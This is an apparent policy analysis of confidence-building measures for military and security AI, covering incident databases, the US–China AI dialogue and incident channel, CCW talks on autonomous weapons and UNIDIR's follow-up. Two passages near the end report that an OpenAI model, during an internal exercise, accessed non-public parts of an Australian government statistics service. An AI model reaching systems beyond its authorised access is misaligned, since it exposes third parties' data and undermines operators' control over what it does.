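For incident sharing, participants wanted a database of security incidents involving foundation models, similar to the near-miss reports that airlines and hospitals file so that others can avoid the same accident. They could not settle what would count as an incident. Possible cases include a model that turns out to be able to design a dangerous chemical and a person who uses an ordinary model to produce disinformation on a large scale. It was also unclear why a government or company would report its own failures, how others could trust the reports while the owner protected trade secrets and users' privacy, and who would pay for staff to check them. One suggestion was a body similar to the computer emergency response teams that handle cyber incidents.

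UNIDIR consulted governments but held no session for companies. The OpenAI–Berkeley workshop included companies, but its named authors worked for American and European organisations, and nobody scored the proposals for political feasibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) acknowledged that all six of the workshop's measures still needed an implementation plan, with a timetable, a division of work between governments and companies, and clear authority for the people who would run them.

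## What governments have agreed since the report

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, a measure UNIDIR did not ask delegates to score. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI, which is closer to what the survey covered. Elsewhere, governments have mostly agreed to keep talking. Agreements are better evidence of what States will accept than delegates' survey answers, because making an agreement takes up officials' time and exposes a government to criticism at home. The resemblance between these agreements and Puscas's list doesn't show that her report influenced anyone, since the idea of a hotline was already familiar from the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

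### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

US and Chinese officials had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The delegations had also been badly matched. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

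Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI at their summit in May 2026. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

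Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the US version of the terms, which includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry, however, called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

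The public terms concern AI incidents in general and do not single out weapons. Wu reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The earlier example of the drifting patrol vessel would probably fall under that memorandum, because it is a military accident and an old-fashioned navigation program might not count as one of a country's "SI models".

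Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises a speech on 10 November in which Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would open a direct line for prompt alerts about serious incidents. UNIDIR's delegates had liked the idea of sharing lessons from testing. Chinese officials did not list these topics in their own public summary, so they may reflect only what Washington wanted.

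It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before that meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI talks. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). When Bessent described the summit the next day, he mentioned neither a session of the dialogue nor a working channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough.

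Bessent reported an understanding between Trump and Xi that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This constraint measure resembles an agreement on unacceptable risks in particular applications, the option from which UNIDIR's delegates expected the most. It also fits Puscas's observation that States tend to accept limits in bilateral deals.

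The limit is vague, though. In the same interview, Bessent described it as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, which is much narrower. An air defence battery that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. "Involved" is also vague, since the Patriot operators in 2003 were involved but barely had time to object. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

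### How the channel fares on the five questions

The questions Puscas recommends asking (who, what, why, when and how) help identify what the two governments still have to settle about the incident channel. The answers below are based on what the governments had made public by mid-November.

| Question | Carrying out the measure | Demonstrating it |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Bessent speaks for the US side, but neither government has named the office that will staff the channel. | Each side can call and see who answers. |
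| What? | A government reports a serious incident involving its own country's models. Nobody has published a threshold. | Without a threshold, neither side can show that the other should have sent an alert. |
| Why? | An early explanation makes it less likely that the other side takes an accident for an attack. | The receiver needs technical details that it can compare with its own records. |
| When? | Alerts should be prompt, with no stated deadline. | The receiver can compare the time of the alert with the time its own systems noticed trouble. |
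| How? | The line is direct, but its form is unknown. | Test calls show that the line works. They cannot show that the other side reports everything. |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps in staffing and thresholds, and noted that the governments have not said what either should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

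Who staffs the talks depends partly on which ministry is in charge. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cites a Reuters report that Bessent would lead for the United States, and the Chinese commerce ministry treats the dialogue as part of the trade consultations. This arrangement gives officials frequent occasions to meet, but it also ties a safety measure to trade, one of the most contentious parts of the relationship. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and a worse dispute of that kind could stop the AI talks as well.

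An existing military line would not be an easy substitute. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the two countries' defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice, and that existing channels lack specialists who could judge how serious an AI incident is. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

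Two days' notice would come too late in the cases that worry specialists most. In September a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, and that the governments could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Their proposals include human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The group's work helps inform official discussions.

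Less dramatic cases may be harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of a service that reports Australian Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individuals. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, it is unclear whether Washington would have been obliged to alert Beijing. Washington could not have done so until OpenAI noticed the problem and reported it to the government. The channel will therefore depend on how quickly companies report to their own governments, which the public terms don't cover.

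Each government can easily check whether the other answers, but has few ways to check whether it reports incidents. For example, if Beijing sends no alert for a year, Washington cannot tell whether nothing happened or Beijing concealed an incident, unless the incident reaches American systems or somebody leaks it.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that these arrangements make more sense as CBMs than as arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no enforcement or verification, but they could still make accidental escalation less likely. She thinks Cold War experience offers some guidance on their prospects, though the present rivalry and the technology both create new problems and opportunities. The two governments compete for military advantage from AI, but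 both fear how it might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of its regime and ruling party, which could make Beijing reluctant to report some incidents to a rival, particularly politically embarrassing ones.

Lonergan's standard seems the right one, but the channel's record so far does not show whether it meets that standard. The agreement shows that two rivals found such a channel acceptable. Even once the channel works, its effect will be hard to see, because officials who clear up a false alarm have good reason to keep quiet about it. Alerting the other side to a failure it had not noticed, or answering a call during a dispute, would be much stronger evidence of good faith. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that Washington and Beijing have sustained talks on shared risks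 when they met regularly, kept the scope narrow and both saw some value in the talks. They cite the two militaries' consultations on maritime safety as a model. This is useful evidence about how to keep a channel open, which is easier than preventing escalation.

### Voluntary measures and the treaty on autonomous weapons

Among the States that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, the main dispute about confidence-building measures is whether they help bring about a treaty or replace one. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement fear that they will replace a treaty, while Türkiye and the United Kingdom want them in any case.

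Non-Aligned states worry that a government that doesn't want a treaty could adopt a few voluntary measures, point to them as proof that it takes the problem seriously, and wait for the pressure for a treaty to fade. But a treaty may take decades, and armed forces can have accidents in the meantime.

Older cases give the British position the most support. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention added their reporting forms to an existing ban, and the voluntary notices of the Helsinki Final Act came eleven years before stricter, verifiable ones. CBMs can therefore exist alongside binding rules and sometimes precede tougher commitments. This doesn't fully answer the Non-Aligned objection, because a useful measure can still serve as an excuse for avoiding a treaty. The strength of that objection depends on whether the States that oppose a treaty would have accepted one if they had no voluntary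 alternative.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and US concern about China's nuclear buildup, neither of which has much to do with voluntary measures. Meanwhile, worries about AI have led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside formal arms control. Perry World House thinks governments may find it easier to agree on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Supporters of confidence-building measures would say these small steps are worth having when treaties fail, though sceptics could reply that they don't make up for the loss of a treaty.

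At a conference of the CCW's members in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit themselves to making it binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. A proposal by seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) to launch negotiations on rules failed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen less favourably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

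Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. The CCW decides by consensus, so either country could have blocked anything stronger. Treaty supporters therefore probably would not have won more in November by refusing to discuss CBMs.

ABC News' account of the outcome does not mention CBMs and gives no sign that any camp has given up its position. States that want a treaty can use the next two years to prepare for one, and their opponents can work towards a voluntary text. If the opponents succeed, the result may look much like the code of conduct that Puscas listed.

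### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has taken up the military uses of AI that the CCW talks leave out. At the end of 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, which recognises both opportunities and risks in military AI (Afina and Paoli, 2025, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*). The Secretary-General then collected views from States and others, including scientists, with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". UNIDIR wrote a briefing note to help governments prepare their answers, and exchanges between States followed in 2026.

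Asking governments to set out their views is close to a mild transparency measure, even though the Assembly's question did not mention CBMs. States in the OSCE exchange views on cyber incidents for much the same purpose. The question covered opportunities as well as challenges, which should please the delegates at UNIDIR's workshop who feared that security talks would dwell on AI's dangers. The request also reflects what delegates there would accept, because collecting views and holding exchanges commits States to much less than a new Group of Governmental Experts, which they had rated lowest.

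The Geneva talks cover autonomous weapons and the General Assembly's process covers other military AI, so an accident that involves a civilian model but looks like an attack could fall outside both. Of these initiatives, the US–China channel comes closest to covering such an accident, but it includes only those two countries.

### UNIDIR's own follow-up

UNIDIR has followed up most on national strategies, the measure delegates found easiest to accept. Its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) appeared in October, three months after Puscas's report. UNIDIR said it started the guidelines because only a handful of national AI strategies had a section on security and defence, and because the Secretary-General had urged States to write strategies quickly. Neither reason depended on the survey. The final version, Lopez Conte's *Guidelines for the Development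 of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), covers technical, legal and political considerations.

The guidelines could make strategies easier to compare, since a reader who knows what a full strategy should contain can see what a government has left out. But they do not address Puscas's objection that a strategy does not create a channel of communication with a rival.

In June 2026 UNIDIR also launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) describes as the umbrella for its work on AI. Robin Geiss, the institute's director, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money. The first three were not among the sponsors of UNIDIR's AI work in 2024. Funding the centre does not commit any of the five to share information with the others.

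The centre's new forum brings together governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) called it the first international forum of its kind. This seems exaggerated, given how many initiatives Romansky had already counted. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

He was more specific about companies. UNIDIR is drafting voluntary guidelines for responsible behaviour by industry, and in October it planned to consult defence technology firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. The guidelines concern AI in the military domain, so they may say little about whom a company should contact if its general-purpose model breaks into a foreign government's computers, as OpenAI's did in Australia.
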